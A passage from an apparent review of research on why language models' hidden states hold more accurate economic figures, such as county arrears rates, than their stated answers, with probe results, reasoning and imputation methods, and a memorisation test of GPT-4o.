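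| Leave the statistic out of the prompt | Whether the probe needs the model to consider that statistic | All datasets; little difference for most firm statistics |
| Train on other statistics or other countries | Whether the model records values in a common form | All datasets; mostly worse than the stated answers |
| Shuffle labels within states | How much accuracy comes from state averages | None found |
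| Apply the trained probe to unrelated text or noise | A response to wording instead of the quantity | Altmeyer and colleagues, inflation and yields |
| Use static word vectors | Information available from the words associated with a name | Population and GDP of countries and cities, in earlier work that Barenholtz cites |
| Use ordinary public data with the same labels | Inference from a few general facts | Past values only, for inflation and yields; missing-value test for regions and firms |
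| Take both estimates from one version of the model | Differences caused by compression | Llama 3 8B and the smaller models, but not Llama 3 70B or Qwen 2.5 32B |

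## Why information in the hidden states may not reach the answer

The model states a less accurate figure for a county's arrears rate than its hidden states would support, whether they contain the rate itself or only facts from which a probe can infer it. Buckmann and colleagues measured this gap but did not set out to explain it. One possible cause is that a reply gives a single likely value and omits the probabilities the model assigns to other values. The information may also emerge too late in the layers, or in a form the output doesn't use. Another possibility is that training against made-up answers discourages the model from guessing. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from tasks other than economic statistics.

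### A single likely value

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15 to unemployment rates of 3.5, 4, 6 and 8% in county A. At a temperature near zero it will state the most likely rate, 4%. Its expected value, which weights each rate by its probability, is higher:

$$0.30\times 3.5 + 0.35\times 4 + 0.20\times 6 + 0.15\times 8 = 4.85$$

Two more invented counties show how this can spoil a ranking.

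| County | 3.5% | 4% | 6% | 8% | Stated answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4 | 4.85 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.20 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 4.82 |

The model gives the same reply for A and B, although its expected rate is much higher for A. C is almost identical to A, but a small shift in probability has made 3.5 the most likely value. The replies therefore rank C below B, even though C's expected value is well above B's. If this happens across thousands of counties, it lowers the rank correlation and would also explain why stated answers bunch on a few values.

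A probe doesn't have this problem, because a regression minimises squared errors and the best guess by that standard is the average. For any guess $g$ at an unknown rate $Y$,

$$E\left[(Y-g)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \left(g-E[Y]\right)^2$$

If the probabilities for county A are right, a guess of 4.85 has an expected squared error of 2.55, which is the variance, and a guess of 4 has one of 3.28.

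Writing a number in pieces can make the reply even worse. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and gives 4.0 a probability of 0.35, 5.1 a probability of 0.25, and 3.2 and 3.6 a probability of 0.20 each. The most likely first digit is 3, with a probability of 0.40, so the model starts with 3 and states a figure with a probability of 0.20, even though 4.0 was the most likely.

To test this explanation, a researcher could compute the expected value from the model's output probabilities and see whether it ranks counties as well as a probe does. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) do something similar with choices instead of figures. They asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, while they gradually strengthened a feature in its hidden states linked to risk aversion. The probability of choosing Treasuries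 rose smoothly, but the stated choice could only be one or the other, so a reader who saw only the replies would have missed most of the change. The experiment has no true figures to compare the replies with, so it can't show how much of the gap this effect explains.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, one model answered YES to every item. Reading its output scores instead of its replies closed about five-sixths of the gap to the probe, which gives a rough idea of what to expect for yes-or-no questions. Working from a model's output won't always recover what a probe finds. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked first some answers that the model never wrote, so averaging over the model's replies could not have recovered them.

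### Too late, or in a form the output doesn't use

A model's layers run in order, so only later layers can use a result that first appears at layer 25. If the answer needs several more steps, the model may not have enough layers left to complete them.

The form of the information matters as well. To choose the next token, the model scores each token $t$ by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ by a fixed set of weights $u_t$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, moving the hidden state by a small amount $\epsilon$ along a direction $w$ changes the lead of token $a$ over token $b$ by

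$$\epsilon\,(u_a-u_b)\cdot w$$

If this product is zero for two tokens, the choice between them doesn't depend on $w$, even if a probe can read a quantity along $w$ perfectly. Information at an earlier layer can affect the answer only if a later layer converts it into a form that these weights pick up.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes a task where information in the hidden states seems not to reach the answer. Models were asked which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly only 50–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. Probes trained on the hidden state at the end of the mixed-notation question identified the larger number 93.5–98.9% of the time.

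The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 8,000 of these comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,600 other comparisons.

| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer after fine-tuning | Stated answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
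| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, chose correctly 94.2% of the time, so a larger model can do much better on the task.

Some of the original failure came from the prompt, which included one worked example. Llama 2 always chose the option in the same position as the example's right answer. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five. Even then, the seven open models did no better than chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

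The researchers presume that four of the seven models had already compared the numbers internally. On the simple test questions, a regression probe could read the size of a number from Mistral's hidden states with a median error of about 2.3%, but comparing two such readings became unreliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. For the four models, a probe trained directly on which number was larger did much better, which it could hardly have done by combining two rough sizes.

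They also suggest that the information arrives too late. Accurate sizes appeared only after several layers, and accurate comparisons appeared even later. Models with better probe scores in their first three layers also tended to give more correct answers. This evidence is weak because the seven models differ in many other ways, and two of the lowest scores for stated answers came from models that ignored the numbers and nearly always chose the option in the same position.

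Fine-tuning is more informative, because it trains the model's stated answers on the same kind of labelled examples that the probe had. Before fine-tuning, the probes were more accurate than the stated answers by 39 percentage points on average. Afterwards the difference was 5 points, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stated more right answers than its probe had found. So labelled examples could close most of the gap on this task. But fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers, so the models may have learned to use a comparison they were already making, or to make it at an earlier layer.

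In the last column, the researchers added a second training goal. The model had to predict the right text and also make the comparison easy for a probe to read nine-tenths of the way through the layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

This raised the average from 91.6% to 94.8%, which suggests that clearer internal information can lead to better answers. But Llama 2 gained only two correct answers out of 1,600, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost ten.

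The idea that information appears too late in the layers to be used looks less convincing for county statistics, because much of the information is readable well before the final layer. Of the layers that Buckmann and colleagues tested, only the earliest, layer 5, did clearly worse than the others. If lateness is part of the problem, reasoning should help, because when a model writes out an intermediate result, that text goes back in at the first layer and all the layers can process it. Buckmann and colleagues did find that a reasoning model stated more accurate figures than a comparable model without reasoning. But reasoning could also help in other ways, such as by recalling related facts, and the hidden-state estimates were still more accurate than the stated figures.

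### A large gap with little hidden knowledge

In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found one of the widest gaps between probes and replies. They gave models sequences of measurements, such as sensor readings of human movement, and asked a multiple-choice question about the class of each sequence. The models saw each sequence as digits, a chart, or both. The researchers then used a probe to predict the class from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

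The scores below are for digits and charts together, averaged over six datasets. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's cases that a method finds with how often it is right when it names that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama, reply | 0.150 |
| Mistral, reply | 0.261 |
| Qwen, reply | 0.242 |
| Choosing a class at random | 0.296 |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 0.583 |
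| Llama, probe | 0.611 |
| Mistral, probe | 0.649 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.672 |

Schumacher and colleagues conclude that prompting hides what the models represent, but most of each probe's lead over the replies must come from the measurements in the prompt and the labels used to train the probe. A probe on the hidden states of a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, still scored 0.583. On a dataset of muscle signals, Llama's replies scored 0.175, while the probe on Llama's hidden states classified every case correctly and the probe on the random model scored 0.933.

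Learned representations mattered more for charts than for digits. With digits alone, the probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.547, slightly below the 0.572 for a model with random weights. With charts alone, it scored 0.678, while the random model scored 0.172, at or near the score for always naming the most common class. The trained models seem to extract useful information from the charts but leave it out of their replies.

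The information doesn't appear late enough in the layers to explain this gap well either. Probes on Qwen picked up useful information in the first two layers, and those on Llama reached their best level by about layer 5 with digits and charts together. Probes on Mistral took until about layer 12, or layer 20 with charts alone.

The wording of the question explains little of the gap between replies and probes. Across ten rewordings, the best and worst F1 scores differed by 0.088 on average, much less than that gap. Adding two worked examples slightly lowered the scores of all three models' replies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score a little, lowered Mistral's and made no difference to Qwen's.

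Repeated sampling didn't help much either. In another test, the model gave the right class on the first try 29.1% of the time, and at least once in 20 tries 34.0% of the time. If the right class had often been a close runner-up, 20 tries should have found it much more often. This result is evidence against the single-value explanation here, but doesn't rule it out. A model could give a class a probability of 1% when it is right and 0.1% when it is wrong, and 20 samples would usually not reveal the difference.

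A simpler explanation is that the models were never shown what each class looks like as a series of numbers. They may represent the shape of a signal without linking it to a class name, and the probe learns that link from its labels. The same could be true of arrears if the model holds only general facts about a county.

### Training that discourages guesses

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. The first produces a base model that continues text. The second, post-training, teaches it, among other things, to follow instructions and avoid inventing facts. Buckmann and colleagues think it plausible that post-training made models less inclined to make educated guesses.

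Their experiments don't test whether post-training suppresses guesses, because all four main models had been through post-training. A direct test would give the same county prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. If post-training does suppress guesses, the base version's stated answers should be closer to its hidden-state estimates than the instruction-tuned version's are. The hidden-state estimates should also be about equally accurate in both versions, since otherwise post-training may have changed what the model represents.

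Outright refusals can't explain the main result, because the model gave a figure almost every time with the completion prompt. Post-training could still have a subtler effect, such as making the model favour common, safe-looking values. But if reluctance to guess were the main problem, we would expect explicitly asking for a best estimate to help. The two prompts that asked for one produced less accurate figures on average than the bare completion prompt. This is only weak evidence against reluctance as the main problem, because those prompts also differ from the completion prompt in other ways.

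The number comparisons show that a gap can exist without post-training. For the three base models in that study (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B), the probes were 40 to 48 points more accurate than the stated answers. The gap was smaller for the four models with further training, at 29 to 40 points. Since the two groups come from different developers and generations, this difference can't show what post-training does to any one model. The number comparisons are also weak evidence about guessing, because each question has a definite answer that the model can work out from the prompt.

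Post-training may also make answers too optimistic. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that links the two, and they tried to reduce this optimism in Gemma 2 9B as it classified company news as good or bad for the share price. When they weakened a positive-sentiment feature in its hidden states, Gemma called fewer news items good, and share prices rose more on average after the items it still called good. So a general tone in the hidden states can distort a stated judgement. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show that post-training caused the distortion.

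### Changing the hidden states

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To find out what the model does use, researchers change a hidden state partway through the layers and let the remaining layers run as usual. The simplest edit adds some amount $\alpha$ of a chosen direction $d$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

If editing the hidden states along a direction changes the answer more than random edits of the same size do, the later layers probably depend on whatever that direction encodes.

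Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *From Parameters to Answers* to study how Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, answers questions about which continent a country is in. For each pair of countries, such as Kenya and China, they found a direction that separated questions about one from questions about the other, excluding the part that tracked the continent. They could identify the right country from this direction at every layer, even when they reworded the question. But removing or reversing the direction detectably affected the answer only from layer 28 onwards.

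So information can be readable long before the model's answer measurably depends on it. Even at layer 32, one of the later layers, removing the country direction lowered Qwen's confidence but left the right continent ahead in all 96 test questions. Reversing the direction put the other country's continent ahead in 15 of them. Only replacing the whole hidden state with the one for the other country changed which continent was ahead in all 96.

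At layer 21, the hidden state was closer to the correct continent than to the other country's continent in 69.8% of questions. The share rose to 96.9% at layer 28 and 100% at layer 33. Qwen's output favored the correct continent every time, so a fact can form quite late and still reach the answer. A delay is more likely to matter when the model has to use the fact in a further step, such as comparing two numbers.

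Wei and colleagues also tested whether the form of an answer matters. They took the direction that separates, for example, Africa from Asia in questions answered with a noun, and applied it to questions that required an adjective, such as "African". This moved the answers towards the other continent in Qwen, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They then asked the models to answer in made-up codes, which the prompt defined ("dax" might mean Africa). The models could answer correctly with some of these codes, but the same edit worked for only one of five usable sets of codes in Qwen and for none in the other two models.

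The edited content was therefore tied to familiar ways of expressing the fact. Something similar could happen with economic figures if a hidden state supports a description such as "high arrears" better than a percentage. Results about continents can't establish this, though, and a single direction may miss other forms in which a model holds the same fact.

Experiments closer to economics give mixed results. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images. One task was about how a city's roads and GDP grow with its population, and another was about how pedestrian activity changes with the mix of land uses. The hidden states differed clearly between prompts that stated the expected relationship and prompts that stated the reverse.

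When the model gave short answers, edits changed its output scores in both tasks, but its final answer for pedestrian activity stayed the same. When it generated whole tables of figures, the edits did not change the measured relationship in any of the six test tables for each task.

This could mean that tables depend on other information, such as the numbers the model has already written. But the two experiments used different directions, so the difference may not come from the type of answer. The model also always chose the most likely token when writing the tables, so an edit could have changed the probabilities of many figures without changing any figure in the table. In the same way, the probabilities for county A could shift while the model's answer stayed at 4%.

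Chen and colleagues did change an economic forecast. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature is meant to represent just one of the many concepts mixed together in the hidden state. Of the 131,072 features available for Gemma 2 9B, they linked 7,278 to economic topics.

Researchers gave Gemma *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and prompted it to forecast whether the news in each would raise or lower 14 economic variables. For the three-month Treasury bill rate, its forecasts were negatively correlated with those of professional forecasters. The disagreement was concentrated in the 2008 financial crisis, when Gemma predicted higher rates. In response to a short test prompt about the crisis, its explanation was that investors would rush to buy safe assets, and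 it omitted the central bank's response.

Strengthening the feature most closely linked to quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds, reversed Gemma's 2008 forecast. With the same edit applied to every article, the forecasts closely followed the professionals' revisions. Gemma's explanation for the test prompt now mentioned rate cuts. Gemma could evidently make the relevant economic argument but hadn't done so without the edit.

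The researchers knew which forecast was wrong and chose a feature likely to correct it. Strengthening that feature may have added information about central banks that Gemma had not extracted from the articles, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states already contained a correct forecast that failed to reach the answer.

Asking the model to explain its own forecasts cannot replace such experiments. Chen and colleagues asked Gemma which topics mattered for each forecast and compared its answers with how much the corresponding features influenced the output. For four of the variables, including the Treasury bill rate, the match was not statistically significant.

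For arrears, a researcher could edit the hidden states of Llama 3 8B along the direction the probe uses and measure the probability of each possible rate. Buckmann and colleagues cite earlier work that changed a model's text by editing its hidden states, so the approach is feasible. If the expected value rose smoothly while the stated figure jumped between a few values, that would support the single-value explanation. If the edit worked at earlier layers but not at layer 25, the information at layer 25 probably comes too late to affect the answer. If the edit had no more effect than a random one at any layer, the model probably doesn't use that direction to produce its figure, even if a probe can read arrears from it accurately.

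## Getting better estimates out of the same model

A user can try to get a better arrears figure without knowing why the stated one is poor. The options depend on whether the user can read the model's hidden states or only chat with it, and on whether true figures are available for some of the places.

### Only a chat window: longer reasoning

An obvious way to seek better estimates is to let the model reason before it answers. Buckmann and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They asked both models for the 18 county and firm statistics, using a sample of 500 counties or firms for each statistic. The median reply was 8 tokens long for Qwen 2.5 and 1,767 for QwQ. At those lengths, estimating one statistic for all 3,142 US counties would take about 25,000 tokens with Qwen 2.5 and 5.6 million with QwQ.

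QwQ's answers were substantially more accurate than Qwen 2.5's for the three county statistics on which Qwen 2.5 did worst, but they were not consistently better. Judging by the order of the labels in Buckmann and colleagues' chart, those three were mortgage arrears, the number of businesses and life expectancy. The paper's introduction says that the reasoning model outperformed Qwen 2.5 but does not mention that the improvement was inconsistent.

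A reply from QwQ about mortgage arrears in Atlantic County, New Jersey, shows how reasoning can both help and hurt. The reply started from a national rate of "around 3-4%" but elsewhere put that rate at about 1.8%. It also raised the possibilities that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 might still matter and that the county might be a bit above the state average because of its economic problems. Adjusting an average for local conditions is a sensible way to estimate, and it could separate counties that would otherwise get the same round number. But if the starting point also varies this much from county to county, the ranking of counties will be less accurate.

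QwQ's training also differed from Qwen 2.5's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, ran a cleaner test on three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. They asked 2,000 factual questions, most of which needed no working out. With reasoning on, all three models answered more questions correctly on the first try. They also answered more questions correctly at least once when given up to 100 tries.

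Part of the benefit came simply from writing more tokens. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with reasoning off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less. On the first set, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the benefit shrank.

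The rest depended on what the model wrote, which was often a list of related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and added them to the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of full reasoning. But when the model invented some of the facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. A user could therefore first ask for facts about a county, such as its main employers and house prices, correct any errors, and then ask for the arrears rate with the corrected list in the prompt. The study didn't test this on economic estimates.

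Reasoning probably helps most when the figure was in the training data but the model can't retrieve it directly. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not otherwise recall, with the largest gains for obscure facts and reversed questions. Reasoning less often produced a fact that the model had not encoded.

The evidence is less encouraging for figures that a model has to estimate. For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) computed 178 statistics from data on salaries, company finance and health. They filtered the data at random to get figures that were unlikely to be in any training text, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than 10 employees. They then tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini with different system prompts, forms of estimate, and either temperatures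 or amounts of reasoning, and found that none of these changes made a consequential difference.

Users may still get better estimates by changing the prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concludes that they don't do their best reasoning about recalled facts by default. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) draws a related lesson from GeoLLM, a 2023 study of socio-economic estimates. Prompts with only a latitude and longitude worked poorly, and adding context about the place brought out the useful information.

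These methods need only a chat window, but users have few ways to notice when they fail. The visible signs are that the model gives the same few figures for many places, and that its reasoning starts from different national averages for different counties.

### Adding a handful of observations

A user with a few real observations can combine them with the model's estimate. Suppose the model puts an average at $m$ with a standard error of $s$, and $n$ random records have an average of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $v$. If both kinds of error follow bell-shaped distributions, the best combination is

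$$\hat\mu = \frac{m/s^2 + n\bar x/v^2}{1/s^2 + n/v^2}$$

If the model estimates an average salary of \$80,000 with a standard error of \$5,000, and five job adverts average \$95,000 with a standard deviation of \$20,000, the combined estimate is about \$83,600. The model's figure gets three-quarters of the weight because its stated error is small. If the model is overconfident and its true standard error is \$15,000, the combined estimate should be about \$91,100.

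Renda and colleagues tested this kind of combination with o4-mini. The table shows how often the model's estimate, alone or combined with the records, was closer to the truth than an estimate from the records alone.

| Data | Model alone vs 5 records | Model and 5 records vs 5 records | Model and 30 records vs 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 71% | 71% |
| Company finance | 51% | 70% | 82% |
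| Health | 74% | 70% | 50% |

For salaries, the model's estimate was usually less accurate than one based on five records, but combining the two still improved on the records alone. For health statistics, adding the model's estimate no longer helped once there were 30 records.

### Predicting wealth from a model's descriptions

Another approach is to ask the model to write about each place, then fit a regression that predicts the figure from the text. This requires true figures to train on, but not the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues did something similar in their study of cities, using features that the model named. Here, the model writes freely and doesn't have to choose the features.

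Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud (2026), in *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, applied this approach to predict household wealth, on an index from 0 to 100, in about 60,000 African neighbourhoods surveyed between 1990 and 2020. They gave language models the year and each place's name and coordinates, but no access to search. A separate text encoder turned what the models wrote into 1,536 numbers, and a ridge regression used these to predict wealth. They also predicted wealth from satellite images and from web text collected by a search agent built on GPT-4.1 Nano.

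The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in wealth that each method explained. A value of zero means the method did no better than the mean baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. The three tests held out random neighbourhoods, whole countries and whole survey years, respectively.

| Source of the prediction | Random neighbourhoods | New countries | New years |
|---|---|---|---|
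| Text by Llama 4 Maverick | 0.668 | 0.440 | 0.609 |
| Text by GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.622 | 0.362 | 0.557 |
| Text by Grok 3 Mini | 0.493 | 0.269 | 0.438 |
| Text by DeepSeek R1 | 0.008 | -0.143 | -0.035 |
| Web text found by the search agent | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.504 |
| Satellite images | 0.634 | 0.446 | 0.569 |
| Llama 4 Maverick's text and satellite images | 0.765 | 0.527 | 0.700 |

Text from Llama 4 Maverick predicted wealth about as well as satellite images did. Combining the two worked clearly better than using either alone, so each must contain information the other lacks. In the random test, the typical error was 10.9 points with the text alone and 9.2 with both, compared with about 19 for guessing the average.

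The text worked much worse in new countries, which suggests that the regression had relied partly on learning how rich each country is. The results also depend heavily on which countries are held out. For text and images together, the 95% interval runs from 0.344 to 0.722. Some of the other published intervals are unreliable, and one doesn't contain its own estimate.

DeepSeek R1 probably failed because of the encoder that turned its text into numbers. Its text scored 0.607 in the random test with a different encoder, which the researchers had trained further on the wealth data. Murugaboopathy and colleagues don't explain the difference. A user who had tried only the first encoder might have concluded that the model had no information about African neighbourhoods. A score near zero on held-out places shows that something has gone wrong, but finding the cause requires changing one step at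 a time.

The models also estimated wealth directly, but the study doesn't report how accurate those estimates were, so it can't show whether the descriptions contain more information than the models' own figures. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the survey results, though they note that the survey data are not openly available and that they found no trend in accuracy over the years that would suggest a leak.

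### Hidden states but no true figures

A user with an open-weight model can train on the model's own stated answers, which researchers call noisy labels because they are often wrong. Buckmann and colleagues combined these labels with true figures for other statistics.

To estimate arrears, for example, they would run a completion prompt for each county and each of the nine county statistics and save the hidden states, giving up to 28,278 training cases. They would pair each hidden state with the county's true figure for eight of the statistics, and with the figure the model stated for arrears. They would put every statistic on the same scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that rents in dollars and rates in percent can be used together.

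They then trained a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 32 units, to predict these figures. They trained it for 20 passes through the data, switching off a random half of the first layer's units at each step. The trained network estimated arrears from the hidden states of the same arrears prompts.

It may seem odd that a network can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose the stated answer for county $i$ is

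$$\tilde y_i = y_i + b(h_i) + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the true figure, $b(h_i)$ is an error shared by counties with similar hidden states, and $e_i$ is an error specific to that county, which averages zero among similar counties. A regression that minimises squared errors aims for the average label among similar counties:

$$E[\tilde y \mid h] = E[y \mid h] + b(h)$$

The county-specific errors cancel out, but the shared error remains. Suppose ten similar counties all have a true arrears rate of 1.2%. If the model states 1% for six of them and 2% for the other four, its average miss is 0.44 percentage points. A network that learned the average would estimate 1.4% for all ten and miss by 0.2 points. It can't remove this remaining error because nothing in the labels shows that they are too high on average.

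Training also has to keep the network from learning the mistakes. If the software always picks the most likely token, the stated answer depends only on the prompt, so a large enough network could learn to reproduce every answer, including the wrong ones. Buckmann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks learn the general pattern first and memorise individual errors later, so they stopped training early. Switching off units also makes memorising harder.

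The network's estimates beat the stated answers almost every time, even for statistics where those answers were already accurate. The average gain in rank correlation was 0.072. A linear model did slightly worse than the network. The network needed the stated answers, because one trained only on the other statistics usually did worse than asking the language model directly.

The result doesn't show how well the method would work with only hidden states and stated answers, without true figures for other statistics. Buckmann and colleagues also don't compare the method with the simpler alternative of predicting the stated arrears rates from the counties' true incomes, rents and other statistics. That would smooth out errors without using hidden states and might achieve much of the same gain.

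The method will fail when the stated answers are uninformative or systematically wrong. For example, a network can't learn anything from Llama 3 8B's answers for hospital beds in German districts, because they are all identical. The model's burglary figures for EU regions are in reverse order, and a network trained on them could learn that order. The method also doesn't correct errors in the overall level. If the model's answer for every county is twice the true rate, and a user converts the network's estimates back to percentages with the average and spread of those answers, the results will also be twice the true rates.

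A user can spot constant answers by looking at them, but needs true figures to detect the other two problems. Checking even a few dozen estimates against official data would help, though a user with that many true figures could also fit a probe to them directly.

### Filling gaps in a table

Someone with true figures can also fine-tune the model on them, with or without a probe loss. But many users just want to fill gaps in a table. Statisticians call this imputation, and the usual methods predict each missing value from the other columns. A county with no recorded unemployment rate might get an estimate based on its income, rent and life expectancy.

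Buckmann and colleagues added hidden states to this process. They ran the generic prompt for each county through Llama 3 8B, took the hidden state at layer 25, and used PCA to reduce it to 25 numbers per county. These numbers became 25 extra columns with no gaps. One pass through the model per county is enough to help fill the gaps in all the other columns.

To measure the benefit, they hid known values and tried to recover them. They hid 10, 25 or 50% of the values in one, two or five columns, and repeated each combination 25 times with different values hidden. They also tried three standard imputation methods. Two of them start with rough guesses, predict each incomplete column from all the others, and repeat this with the improved guesses. One uses linear regression and the other random forests. The third method, a Gaussian copula, converts each column to a bell-shaped scale and uses the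 correlations between columns.

The extra columns reduced the error in all five datasets. The average reduction for US counties was 14%, which would lower an error of 0.50 standard deviations to 0.43.

Some of that gain may come from information available without a language model. The baseline used only the numeric columns, which don't directly identify a county's state. The county's prompt names the state, and the 25 hidden-state numbers probably reflect it. Since the withheld values were chosen at random, the methods could also learn from other counties in the same state. A fairer baseline would include a column for the state, which is easy to add, but Buckmann and colleagues don't report one.

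Gaps in real data are rarely random. Official arrears data cover only some counties, and if the missing ones are mostly small, the model has probably read least about them. A 14% gain on randomly hidden values could then overstate the improvement on the real gaps. A user can check this by hiding known values for the counties most like the missing ones, such as the smallest with a recorded rate, and comparing the errors with and without the hidden-state columns. If the extra columns don't help there, it's better to leave them out.

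### Estimating small areas from large ones

Sometimes a statistic exists for states but not for counties. Buckmann and colleagues borrow the term "super-resolution" from image processing for the task of estimating the missing detail. They trained a probe on the hidden states for prompts about large areas, such as "The unemployment rate in California in 2019 was", and then applied it to the same kind of prompt about smaller ones. They tried this in three datasets:

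| Dataset | Large areas for training | Small areas to estimate | Small areas per large area |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | 3,142 | 62 |
| EU | 244 | 1,165 | 5 |
| Germany | 38 | 401 | 11 |

The 51 US areas are the states and Washington, DC. In all three datasets, the researchers had true figures for the small areas but used them only to score the results.

The probe ranked the small areas better than the model's stated answers did on most statistics. A naive method gives each small area the figure for the large area that contains it, so every county in Alabama gets Alabama's unemployment rate. This method did well on many of the German statistics, but on the US data it did worse than both the probe and the stated answers.

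The number of small areas per large area may explain much of this. A German government district contains about 11 districts on average, and these may have quite similar economies, so copying the government district's figure to each of them loses little. A US state has about 62 counties, often including both big cities and remote rural areas, and copying gives them all the same value. The naive method already uses the true state figures, so the probe could hardly rank states better. Most of its lead on the US data must therefore come from ranking counties within a state better.

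Population was a clear exception, with the probe doing worse than random guessing. Buckmann and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that population is a total, while most of the other statistics are rates or averages. A state's unemployment rate is a weighted average of its counties' rates, so both are on the same scale, but its population is the sum of its counties' populations. Even the smallest state has over half a million people, far more than most counties, so the probe has to estimate populations far outside the range of its training data.

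This explains why the estimates would be too high, but not why the order is wrong. The order could be wrong because the features that distinguish California from Wyoming may not be the ones that distinguish a large county from a small one. The state's name in a county prompt may also mislead the probe, since "Texas" could raise the estimate for every county in Texas, including those with only a few hundred people. Population density avoids the problem of scale, and Buckmann and colleagues report no such failure for density in German districts.

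A user can detect errors in the overall level without any county data by adding the estimates back up. The estimated county populations should sum to the state's total, and the estimated unemployment rates, weighted by the size of each county's labour force, should average to the state's rate. For a statistic like unemployment, the user can also correct the difference. If $Y$ is the known state rate, $\hat y_c$ the estimate for county $c$ and $w_c$ its share of the state's labour force, then

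$$\hat y_c' = \hat y_c + \left(Y - \sum_k w_k \hat y_k\right)$$

Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 4%, and its two counties have three-quarters and one-quarter of the labour force. If the probe estimates 3% and 5%, the weighted average is 3.5%, so the user adds half a percentage point to each estimate and gets 3.5% and 5.5%. The adjusted estimates match the state's official rate and keep the probe's ranking of the counties. Buckmann and colleagues don't report trying this adjustment. It can't show whether the probe ranked the counties correctly, because swapped estimates could be adjusted to match the state's rate just as well. Checking the ranking requires true figures for some of the counties.

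## How far to rely on a stated economic figure

People who ask a language model for an economic figure may trust a fluent answer that is worse than what the same model could supply, such as the arrears rates that Llama 3 8B states for US counties. They may also make the opposite mistake of taking a wrong answer or a refusal as proof that the model lacks the information.

Underestimating what a model remembers does the most harm in forecasting tests. A researcher might ask a model to forecast 2009 from the data available in 2008, although its training text almost certainly covers 2009. If the researcher wrongly believes that the model doesn't remember the outcome, or that an instruction has stopped the model from using it, they will mistake recall for forecasting skill.

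### Recall before and after the training cutoff

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o's recall of economic and financial series. They ran a fixed version of the model at temperature zero, with training data ending in October 2023. In each prompt, they named a series and a date, such as the closing value of the S&P 500 share index on a given day, and asked for a precise figure and a confidence from 0 to 100. The dates ran from January 1990 to February 2025, so the last 17 months fell after the cutoff.

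| Series | Average miss before cutoff | Average miss after cutoff | Right direction before | Right direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 83% | 31% |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 93% | 56% |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points | 97% | 100% |
| S&P 500 | 0.61% | 16.87% | 81% | 46% |
| Dow Jones | 0.53% | 13.01% | 81% | 49% |
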